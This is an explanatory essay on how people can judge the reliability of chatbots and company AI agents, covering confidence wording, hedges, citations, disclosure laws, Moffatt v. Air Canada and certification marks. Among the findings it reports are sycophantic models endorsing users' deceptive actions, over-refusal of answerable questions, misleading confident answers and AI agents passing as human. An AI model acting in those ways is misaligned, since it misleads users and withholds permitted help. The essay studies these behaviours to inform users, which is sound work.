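If a robotaxi stops and there is no red light, queue or other obstacle, a pedestrian can infer that it has probably detected her, or at least something where she is standing. She can't infer that it will stay still, since a robotaxi has stopped for a school bus and then driven past it. She also can't infer anything about traffic in the next lane. It is reasonable for her to cross in front of the car if she checks that lane and watches the car's wheels. If they start to turn, she should get out of the way, whatever the car's display shows.

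## Does the way a chatbot talks show whether it can be relied on?

When a pedestrian sees a car brake, the car has already begun to stop. A chatbot's confident wording gives no similar evidence that its answer is right, because the software can state a false claim as confidently as a true one.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. Each person saw one right or wrong answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The correct drug answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and a maximum of 2,400 mg a day, while the wrong one gave 500 mg and 7,400 mg. Both were written in the same calm prose and ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers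 at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63.

Most participants also saw a label or phrase indicating high or low confidence, which the researchers had attached to right and wrong answers alike. Answers marked high-confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low-confidence scored 3.62. These uninformative labels therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

### Why a fluent style is cheap

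Spence argued that a signal is informative only if good sellers can send it more easily than bad ones. Fluent talk about drug doses roughly meets this condition among people, because it usually takes some training to sound like a pharmacist. A language model learns this way of talking from text, whether or not it gets the doses right, so a poor system can sound like a pharmacist as easily as a good one.

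Researchers rely on this when they need convincing false answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write true and false answers to the same questions, with the true answer as a pattern for the false one. They showed 599 people 18 questions each. These participants did better than those who saw the screenshots, and rated true answers about 0.8 points higher than false ones on a five-point scale. Since the style was much the same, they were presumably drawing on what they already knew about health, law or geography. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a subject because she knows nothing about it can't do that.

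### Confident wording and long explanations

Language models have some internal information about when they are likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer, which users normally never see, with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Each of the 301 participants read and judged a model's answers to 40 questions.

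The score for these estimates is how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%.

We can turn these scores into rough likelihood ratios by assuming that the estimates for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that an answer is "convincing" when its estimate is above the midpoint between the two averages. People would then find an answer convincing only about 1.3 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. For the models' internal probabilities, the ratio would be a little over 2.

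Steyvers and colleagues gave other participants long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) or a bare answer with a statement of confidence (9 words). The longer the explanation, the surer people were that the answer was right, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with bare answers.

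The models in these experiments were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, so their error rates are out of date. The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, which probably explains part of the participants' overconfidence. Answers from models of that period rarely expressed doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that when researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the answers marked as confident were wrong.

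More recent chatbots hedge often. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges that users had shared publicly or agreed to release, the latest from October 2025. They searched for typical phrases expressing uncertainty and found them in 62% of Grok's answers. Hedging that common can't do much to help users tell which answers are doubtful.

The findings about readers are less likely to go out of date, and the results of the drug-dose experiment, run in June 2025, are consistent with them. But the newest models in any of these studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. A user would have to learn from published test results how often a chatbot of late 2026 is wrong when it sounds sure.

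### What a hedge does to the reader

If confident wording persuades people too easily, hedging might help. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer, and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge.

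| What participants saw | Share of their answers that matched the AI's | Share of their answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges brought people's accuracy back almost to the level of the group without AI. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

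This result is surprising because the researchers assigned the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio was 1. The hedges seem to have worked by making people warier. When an answer opened with a first-person hedge, the share of participants who said they had relied on the AI fell from 73% to 57%, and the share who searched the internet rose from 23% to 34%. Wariness helps when half the answers are wrong. If the search engine had been right 95% of the time, the same random hedges would mostly have led people to check correct answers.

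People were also less willing to use the search engine when it hedged in the first person. Their willingness was 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* found a similar bias against uncertain wording among the raters whose preferences developers use to train models. Training a model to please such raters will tend to make it sound surer than it should.

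Hedges seem to prompt less checking outside the laboratory than in it. In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, the odds that a user would ask the chatbot to support its answer instead of carrying on were about 10% higher if the answer was hedged. The logs don't record whether users opened another tab to check, so the true effect may be larger.

### Reasons and citations

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, but a consistent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. The stated reasons also need not be the ones that produced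 the answer, and a model can write them whether or not the answer is true.

Links to sources did better than any other feature in that experiment. They made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though explanations did more to increase reliance on right answers.

A link is different from a mention of a source, however. Biswas and Lin looked at 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply from the user. Their search flagged 31.9% of these answers as invoking research, reports, experts or other authorities, while only 1.33% contained a web address. About a third of the flagged answers were probably false alarms, which leaves about 16 appeals to authority for every web address. Exporting the conversations also removed some of the chatbots' links, so users may have seen more links than the records contain. Even so, appeals to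 authority and web addresses were almost uncorrelated, so a phrase such as "experts agree" is hardly a sign that an answer includes a link.

### Warmth and agreement

A developer can make a chatbot sound warm just by adding a line to its instructions, but people may still read warmth as competence. Nahar and colleagues had participants rate their AI system on words such as "friendly" and "likable" as well as "competent" and "reliable". The ratings were so closely correlated that a single score could represent them all. This doesn't prove that friendliness creates trust, because accurate answers could also make a system seem more likable. But in the driving simulator experiment by Waytz and colleagues, giving a car a name and a voice did raise people's trust in it. In *Earned, Not Manufactured*, Gulati (2026) argues that such human-like cues can lead people to trust a chatbot whether or not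 it meets any standard of trustworthiness.

Agreement is a more dangerous cue because it feels like confirmation that the user's own judgment is sound. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions 50% more than human advisers did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody.

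The paper also describes two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. Developers therefore have a reason to keep this behaviour, even though it made the advice worse. The rates may be different for models released since then.

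If a chatbot takes the user's side whether she is right or wrong, its support is almost no evidence that she is right. An objection from the same chatbot is better evidence because it goes against the chatbot's usual tendency.

### Refusals and statements about itself

Nahar and colleagues tested whether people think a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer is more careful, and its other answers more reliable. Some participants used a system that answered all 18 questions, and others used systems that refused two or four of them. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Giving a reason for the refusal helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

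When a system refused some questions, participants did not rate its other answers as any more accurate. In this experiment they were right, because half of those answers were false in every group. In practice, refusals and accuracy can go together. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 made up the fewest answers when it replied, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. A single refusal therefore gives a user little idea of how far to trust the next reply.

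A user can also ask the chatbot whether it is sure, though this was one of the least common checks among the 1,000 American users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed. The researchers also interviewed eight users and found that the reply is easy to misread. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence is less accurate than the probability that researchers can read out from inside it.

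A chatbot's statement that it is safe, or that experts have tested it, is even weaker evidence, because an untested system can produce the same sentence. The only useful part is a detail the user can look up elsewhere, such as the tester's name or a report's title.

More specific statements about a system's limits may do a little good. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such statements with an image classifier that scores photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. The 418 British participants each judged 15 cases after one of five introductions. One introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal. Compared with an introduction without examples, it made a significant difference to how closely people's case-by-case ratings matched the system's performance in seven of 12 analyses,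 but no lasting difference to their trust in the system as a whole.

Participants' ratings also did not become better matched to the system's performance over the 15 cases. Unlike the people in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, they never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Chatbot users often don't find out which answers are right either. The system in this study was a classifier, not a chatbot, but a one-line notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives users much less information than the demonstration did, and it would be surprising if it had more effect.

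### When the wording follows measured confidence

A chatbot's wording could be much more useful if developers tied it to the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues examined a rule with two probability thresholds. The answer begins with "I am not sure" if the probability is below the lower threshold, "I am somewhat sure" if it is between the two, and "I am sure" if it is above the upper one.

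The researchers tested this rule without building a chatbot that follows it. Their participants had seen the three wordings on all kinds of answers, and the researchers kept only the ratings for answers where the wording happened to fit the rule. For all three models, these ratings were closer to the model's true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings of people who had read ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that people can use honest hedges.

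The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. Across these experiments, when people overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. People could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Those who can search elsewhere, as participants in the medical experiment could, would probably benefit more from such a warning.

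A user who reads "I am fairly sure" can't tell whether the phrase is based on a measurement or is just a habit of style. To find out, somebody with access to the model has to compare its wording with its error rate, and repeat the comparison when the developer replaces the model. Even if those older models' wording had matched their error rates perfectly, its likelihood ratio would have been only a little over 2.

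### Checks that a user can make

In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 96% of users said they verified a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, though only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said on the subject.

Some of the best evidence supports opening a cited source, since links reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. But a link helps only if the user reads the source. In the medical experiment, participants opened a link for about a third of the questions, yet said about twice as often that they had relied on their own reading of the sources. One said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer. It is better to find the sentence in the source that supports the claim, which will expose an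 invented or misreported source. This won't reveal whether the source itself is wrong, and it doesn't test the other claims in the answer.

In the medical experiment, people who saw no AI answers nearly always searched the internet, and they got 74% of the questions right in about 1.6 minutes per question. Those who saw unhedged AI answers got 64% right and took 2.1 minutes. This shows that an ordinary search can catch many of a bad chatbot's mistakes. It doesn't show that searching beats a good chatbot, because the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time.

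Asking the same question again in a fresh chat is a quick check, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite several studies in which models changed their answers when somebody asked again, rephrased the question or challenged the first reply. Opening a new chat is better than typing "are you sure?", since a model may drop a correct answer when challenged. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it repeats 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A repeated answer is then wrong about 7% of the time, and when the answer changes, the first one was wrong about 47% of the time. A change is a good reason to look further, but agreement is only mild reassurance, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Asking a different chatbot has a similar weakness if both learned the error from the same sources.

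A user who wants advice about a quarrel can describe it in a new chat without saying which person she is. This removes the chatbot's most obvious opportunity to flatter her. The sycophancy experiments give a reason to try this, but they did not test whether it works.

A user can also test the chatbot on questions she can already answer. Knowing whether an answer is right affects trust far more than the chatbot's style does. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer in the screenshot was right, trust no longer differed between the kinds of label. In the groups that had seen a confidence cue, trust rose by about half a point on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.4 points after a wrong one. The larger drop is reasonable, as it would be after a robotaxi crash.

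A chatbot that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly could still have an error rate of up to 14%, and that bound holds only for questions of the same kind. A nurse can test a chatbot on drug doses she knows and learn something about its other answers on drug doses. Most users can test it only on subjects they know but then rely on it for subjects they don't, where it may be much worse.

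## Can a customer tell what a company's AI agent is and who answers for it?

A customer asks the chat agent on an airline's website whether the airline will refund part of her fare. She can't test the agent with questions she already knows the answers to, because she doesn't know the airline's refund rules. But she has an advantage over someone who asks a general chatbot about a drug dose, because she is asking what the company itself will do, and a court may hold the company to the answer.

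To rely on that, she needs to know whether she is dealing with an AI, which company runs it and what it may promise.

### Can people recognise an AI that doesn't identify itself?

A customer can't reliably tell from the conversation alone whether they are talking to a person or a program. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a human-like character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, even though they knew one of the two was a program and were trying to identify it. A customer asking about a refund has less reason to check, and GPT-4.5 is now an old model.

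Companies can also lose money by disclosing that a sales agent is a chatbot. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Luo, Tong and colleagues, describes sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots sold as much as proficient human staff when customers weren't told they were talking to one, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by almost 80%. The drop shows why lawmakers might not want to leave disclosure to the seller. It doesn't prove that disclosure made customers better off, because some may have turned down an offer that suited them.

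### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. An airline that builds its own chatbot is therefore a provider. The Digital Omnibus, this year's amendment to the Act, did not delay this duty. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it gave systems already on the market until 2 December to meet a separate requirement, which is to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate.

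The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as disclosure. Companies may choose their own wording, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", but they must tell people clearly, no later than the first interaction. It is not enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, call the agent an "assistant", or state generally that services on the website use AI. The agent must also disclose what it is when asked, and the Commission expects reminders to be needed in riskier settings, including financial advice and complaints handling.

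The main exception applies when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that she was dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding tool sold only to professional developers can qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot that customers might mistake for a person can't. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, but not those the public uses to report crimes.

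The rule excludes simple automatic replies because they are not AI. It also excludes messages that an employee writes with help from AI, as long as the employee properly reviews and sends them, so a customer who sees no notice may still be reading text that an AI wrote.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "obvious" means.

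### The American rules

The United States has no general federal requirement that companies disclose their use of chatbots. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that the ban on deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, can still require disclosure when customers would not expect a chatbot and its presence is likely to affect what they choose or do. Several states have added their own rules.

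| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the company must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | An AI deals directly with people | Inform them clearly by the first interaction | Obvious AI, and some crime-fighting systems |
| California's bot law | Somebody uses a bot online to deceive people about what it is and what it tells them, in order to make a sale or sway a vote | Disclose the bot clearly and conspicuously | Bots used without that intent |
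| Maine | A chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | Notify the consumer clearly and conspicuously that it is not human | Bots that nobody reasonable would take for a person |
| New Jersey | A bot deals with people about the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate | Disclose it clearly and conspicuously at the start | Other kinds of trade |
| Utah, ordinary purchases | The customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a human or an AI | Disclose that it is generative AI and not a human | Customers who don't ask |
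| California's AB 1609, from January 2027 | A large company's service chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human | Disclose clearly and conspicuously, in the same medium as the conversation | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less, and some communications by hospitals |

California's existing law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, would do little for the airline customer. It applies only if the company intends to mislead her about the bot's identity in order to deceive her about the content of the conversation. An airline that uses an unlabelled bot in an honest attempt to explain its refund rules probably doesn't break the law. DLA Piper notes that such intent is often hard to prove. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

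Maine's law is easier to apply because it depends on how the chatbot appears to consumers. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) makes a breach an unfair trade practice and does not require proof that a consumer was misled.

In Utah, a customer usually has to ask whether a company's agent is an AI. The Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025) specifies a "clear and unambiguous request", so "Are you a human or an AI?" should work, but a vaguer question may not. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* adds that the same rules require a prominent notice, even if the customer doesn't ask, in higher-risk dealings with regulated occupations, such as financial, health or legal services. A company can also avoid penalties for failing to answer if its agent identifies itself as an AI at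 the start of the conversation and throughout.

California's new law, which the governor signed on 28 September, goes further than disclosure. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), during business hours large companies must let customers ask for a human, and must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, so a customer who can't reach anybody cannot sue under this law herself.

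Two other kinds of law mostly don't address this question. Laws on companion chatbots generally exempt customer service. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before the old law took effect, and Wilson (2026) reports in *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year* that the new version is about decisions. For example, a bank there will have to tell a loan applicant if it plans to use AI to decide on the application, and the applicant can appeal.

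### Does an AI notice help?

The European Commission says one purpose of Article 50 is to help people calibrate their trust. The best recent test suggests that a notice does little to help people who already know they are using a chatbot.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. Another saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the conversation. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

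The plain notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, find it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The largest effect, on how morally trustworthy the chatbot seemed, was 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw that warning would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who saw no label. The chance would be 50% if the warning had no effect.

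None of the labels had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. I think the second claim is less certain than the first. The two warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by only slightly more, 0.11. The margins of error also allow for an effect of about 0.2, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 or more would matter. So the warnings may have helped a little, but clearly not much.

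The plain notice probably failed because most participants in a study like this would assume they were talking to a chatbot even without a banner. Customers in the sales calls had no such expectation, and the same information eliminated most of the sales. A notice can therefore matter a great deal to someone who thinks she is talking to a person.

The airline customer still can't tell from the notice whether the answer about her refund is correct. Every chatbot that follows the law has a notice, whether its answers are good or bad, so seeing one is almost no evidence of accuracy (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

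A customer also can't infer much from a missing notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI agents handle 90 of every 100 service chats and that 81 of those 90 identify themselves. Of the 19 chats without a notice, nine are with an AI and ten with a person. The customer would learn more by asking. If the agent says it is an AI, she can believe it, since a human employee has little reason to claim that. A reply that it is human is weaker evidence, because a company willing to break the disclosure rules could have its AI agent say so.

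### The company, the model and the agent's powers

A customer who typed in an airline's web address herself or opened its app can be fairly sure that the airline runs the chat. If she followed a link in a message, she can't be, because a fraudster who copies the airline's website can also copy its chat window and AI notice.

The question is harder to answer when an agent contacts the customer first, for example by email. The European Commission interprets Article 50 as requiring agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts to disclose whom they are acting for, but such a disclosure is easy to fake. The Commission's guidelines mention a better method, an electronic credential from a digital identity wallet that proves who the agent is and what it has authority to do. This is only an example of how a company could comply, so customers can't expect it yet. For now,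 the customer can check with the company through an address or phone number she finds herself.

A customer often can't find out which model writes the answers. None of the rules in the table requires the company to name it. The Commission considers a statement such as "this system uses LLMs" insufficient by itself, because it doesn't make clear to an ordinary person that she is dealing with a machine. She can ask the agent, but the company may have told it to give only a brand name, and a model can get its own name wrong.

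Without the model's name, a customer can't look up its published test results or notice when the company replaces it. Even so, the name has limited use, because an agent can give a wrong refund rule when the company has supplied it with an outdated policy, and no test of the underlying model would reveal that.

The customer also cannot see what the agent has the power to do. Some agents can issue a refund, while others can only describe the rules. An action she can check is better evidence than a promise, much as a robotaxi's braking is better evidence than its lit display. If the refund appears in her booking, or the airline sends a confirmation from its usual address, she no longer has to wonder whether the agent had the authority to offer it.

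### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Often the customer has only the agent's promise and finds out later that it was wrong. This happened to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ruled on his case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

On the day of the death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with a different rule, under which the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

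Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether passengers could apply afterwards. Moffatt then paid $794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

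Air Canada told the tribunal, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

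Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and should not have to check one against the other.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than treating the chatbot's promise as a contract. Moffatt proved the five things this claim requires: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it was careless in making the statement, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the customer lost money as a result.

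Rivers awarded $650.88 for the difference in fares, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the ruling give a difference of $670.88, but the ruling contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

Other customers might not get the same result, because a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy, and an employee represented it. A company that produced clear terms, or a visible warning to check the chatbot's answers, might do better. Such a warning could help the company argue that the customer was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot, so a notice meant to protect customers might also weaken their claims. Even without a warning, a customer would struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on an absurd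 promise, such as 40% interest on a savings account.

The ruling also depended very little on how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about that. A customer can therefore win such a case without knowing which model she was dealing with.

### Laws that close off the "it was the AI" defence

Two American states have put a similar principle into law. Utah's legislators were already considering a bill when the Moffatt ruling came out, and enacted it a month later. According to AGORA's summary, *Utah SB 149, Section 13-2-12* (2024), the law bars companies from using generative AI as a defence when they break consumer protection law, and sets fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The current version, which the Utah Legislature amended this year, covers cases where the AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it.

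California's law applies to more than consumer disputes. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

These laws take away one excuse, but the customer or a public authority still has to show that the company broke some other rule. The company can still argue that the statement was true, that it took reasonable care or that nobody lost anything.

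### Is liability itself an assurance?

Liability has an advantage over every signal discussed so far because it doesn't require the customer to judge the agent. If the company has to pay for wrong answers, she is protected even when she can't recognise one. The company can read the logs and correct the agent, and liability gives it a reason to do so. Liability works somewhat like the guarantees Akerlof listed, except that the law imposes it.

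But this only works if customers notice the error and pursue it. Moffatt waited 15 months for $812.02. If a chatbot misled 100 customers in the same way and only one brought a claim, the company would pay $812 and keep about $650 from each of the other 99, or more than $64,000. Private claims would give it almost no financial reason to fix the chatbot. Fines could change that. If a regulator treated each wrong answer as a violation and imposed Utah's maximum fine for each, the same 100 answers would cost the company $250,000.

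A refund can make up for an unnecessary fare, but money can't make up for a missed funeral or a dangerous dose of medicine.

Another limitation is that the law applies to careful and careless companies alike, so it doesn't help a customer choose between two airlines. A voluntary promise could help. If an airline publicly promised to honour whatever its agent told customers about fares, the promise would cost it little if the agent was accurate and a lot if it wasn't, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal. The customer would still have to check what the promise excluded.

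I think liability is fairly good assurance when the sum is modest, the company is easy to identify and the customer has kept a record. It is a much weaker reason to believe the agent's answers are correct.

### What to save

Because Moffatt had a screenshot, nobody disputed what the chatbot had written. A customer should save her question and the full answer, with the date, time and web address visible. If the chat offers a transcript, she should download it before closing the window. She should also capture any AI notice or warning, since the company may later rely on it.

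The customer also needs evidence that she acted on the answer. Moffatt had dated receipts, which can show that a customer paid after the chat, and an application sent within the time limit, which shows that the customer followed the instructions.

It is harder to prove what was said on a phone call. The tribunal accepted Moffatt's account of the $380 fare partly because Air Canada offered no evidence to contradict it, and a better-prepared company might have done so. After a call with a voice agent, the customer can email the company a summary of what the agent said and ask for confirmation.

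Before paying, a customer should open any link in the agent's answer and save that page too. Moffatt was not legally obliged to do this, but the linked page would have revealed the contradiction before the flights instead of months later. If the page contradicts the answer, the customer can ask the company to confirm in writing which is right.

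## What do certification marks and operating permits certify?

A screenshot helps a customer only after an agent has misled her. Certification marks and operating permits are supposed to help earlier, because they involve a check before the agent meets the public. A certification mark means that an organization has found a product, or the company behind it, to meet a stated standard. An operating permit is an authority's permission to run a service. What gets checked varies a lot, and sometimes the maker does the checking.

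No mark or permit in the table certifies a rate of harm, such as a maximum number of injuries per million miles or wrong answers per thousand.

| Mark or permit | What the checker examines | Who checks | Who pays | How a layperson can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for a company's management of AI | Company procedures and records | A private certification body | The company | The certifier's register |
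| EU's CE mark for high-risk AI (not required until December 2027) | The system's technical documents and the maker's quality procedures | Usually the maker | The maker | A planned EU database, for most listed uses |
| Audit against UL 4600, a standard for driverless products | The written argument that the product is safe | An auditor, usually one the company hires | The company | Whatever the company or auditor publishes |
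| Singapore's cybersecurity label | A device's protection against hacking | The maker, plus a laboratory for the two higher levels | The maker | The government's list of labelled products |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | A device's protection against hacking | A laboratory and a label administrator | The maker | A planned public registry |
| US vehicle certification label | Equipment such as brakes and lights | The maker | The maker | The label by the driver's door |
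| California deployment permit | Test miles and a safety case | State officials | The company, for the testing and the safety case | The state's public list |
| California passenger-service approval | A passenger safety plan | State officials | The company, for the plan | A published letter and a carrier number |
| British authorisation (planned) | Whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The transport secretary | The company, if the rules impose fees | A public register |

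### Certificates for a company's procedures

An AI company's website may show a badge for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO, the international standards organisation, describes this as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. NSF's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a sales page from a company that audits against the standard, lists leadership, risk assessment, performance evaluation and controls on bias and data among the topics it covers. An auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for investigating wrong answers and whether its staff follow it, but doesn't have to measure how often the chatbot gives wrong answers.

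*Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023), from BSI, Britain's national standards body, describes the standard as a framework "within which AI products can be developed". The certificate therefore applies to the organisation, and two certified companies may run chatbots with very different error rates. Companies that submit to audits may be more careful on average, but the certificate does not show how often their products cause harm.

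Private certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO, and the company seeking a certificate chooses and pays its certifier. On its page, NSF invites these companies to choose it as their "trusted auditor" and suggests a trial audit first. The certifiers now have a standard of their own, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes as supporting their competence, consistency and reliability. It should help keep out poor auditors, but the company under audit is still the certifier's customer.

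To check a badge, a customer needs the certificate, which states the certifier, the expiry date and the scope. The scope matters most, because a company can have just one department or service certified and still put the badge on its home page. The customer can look up the certificate in the certifier's register or in IAF CertSearch, an international database. She usually can't read the audit report, so she won't learn what the auditor found wrong.

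### The CE mark

A manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that its product meets the EU rules that apply to it. The AI Act extends the mark to high-risk systems, such as those used to sort job applications or assess whether somebody can repay a loan. This year's amendment postponed the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. A delivery robot may already have a CE mark, but as of December 2026 the mark covers older rules, such as those on machinery and radio equipment, and is no evidence that the robot's AI meets the new ones.

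Even after those dates, the mark will usually rest on self-declaration, the maker's own statement that its product meets a rule, with no outside check before sale. For most uses on the list, the maker will check its own documents and quality procedures and sign the declaration. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, will need an outside body to assess them. When an outside body takes part, its four-digit number appears beside the mark, and anyone can look it up in the European Commission's list of approved bodies.

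Most of the agents covered here will never need the mark for their AI. An airline's refund chatbot is not normally high-risk, and robotaxis come under separate vehicle-approval law.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars give way to pedestrians at night, break this down into claims about detecting people, predicting their movements and braking, and attach test results to each one. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument should cover for a driverless product, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

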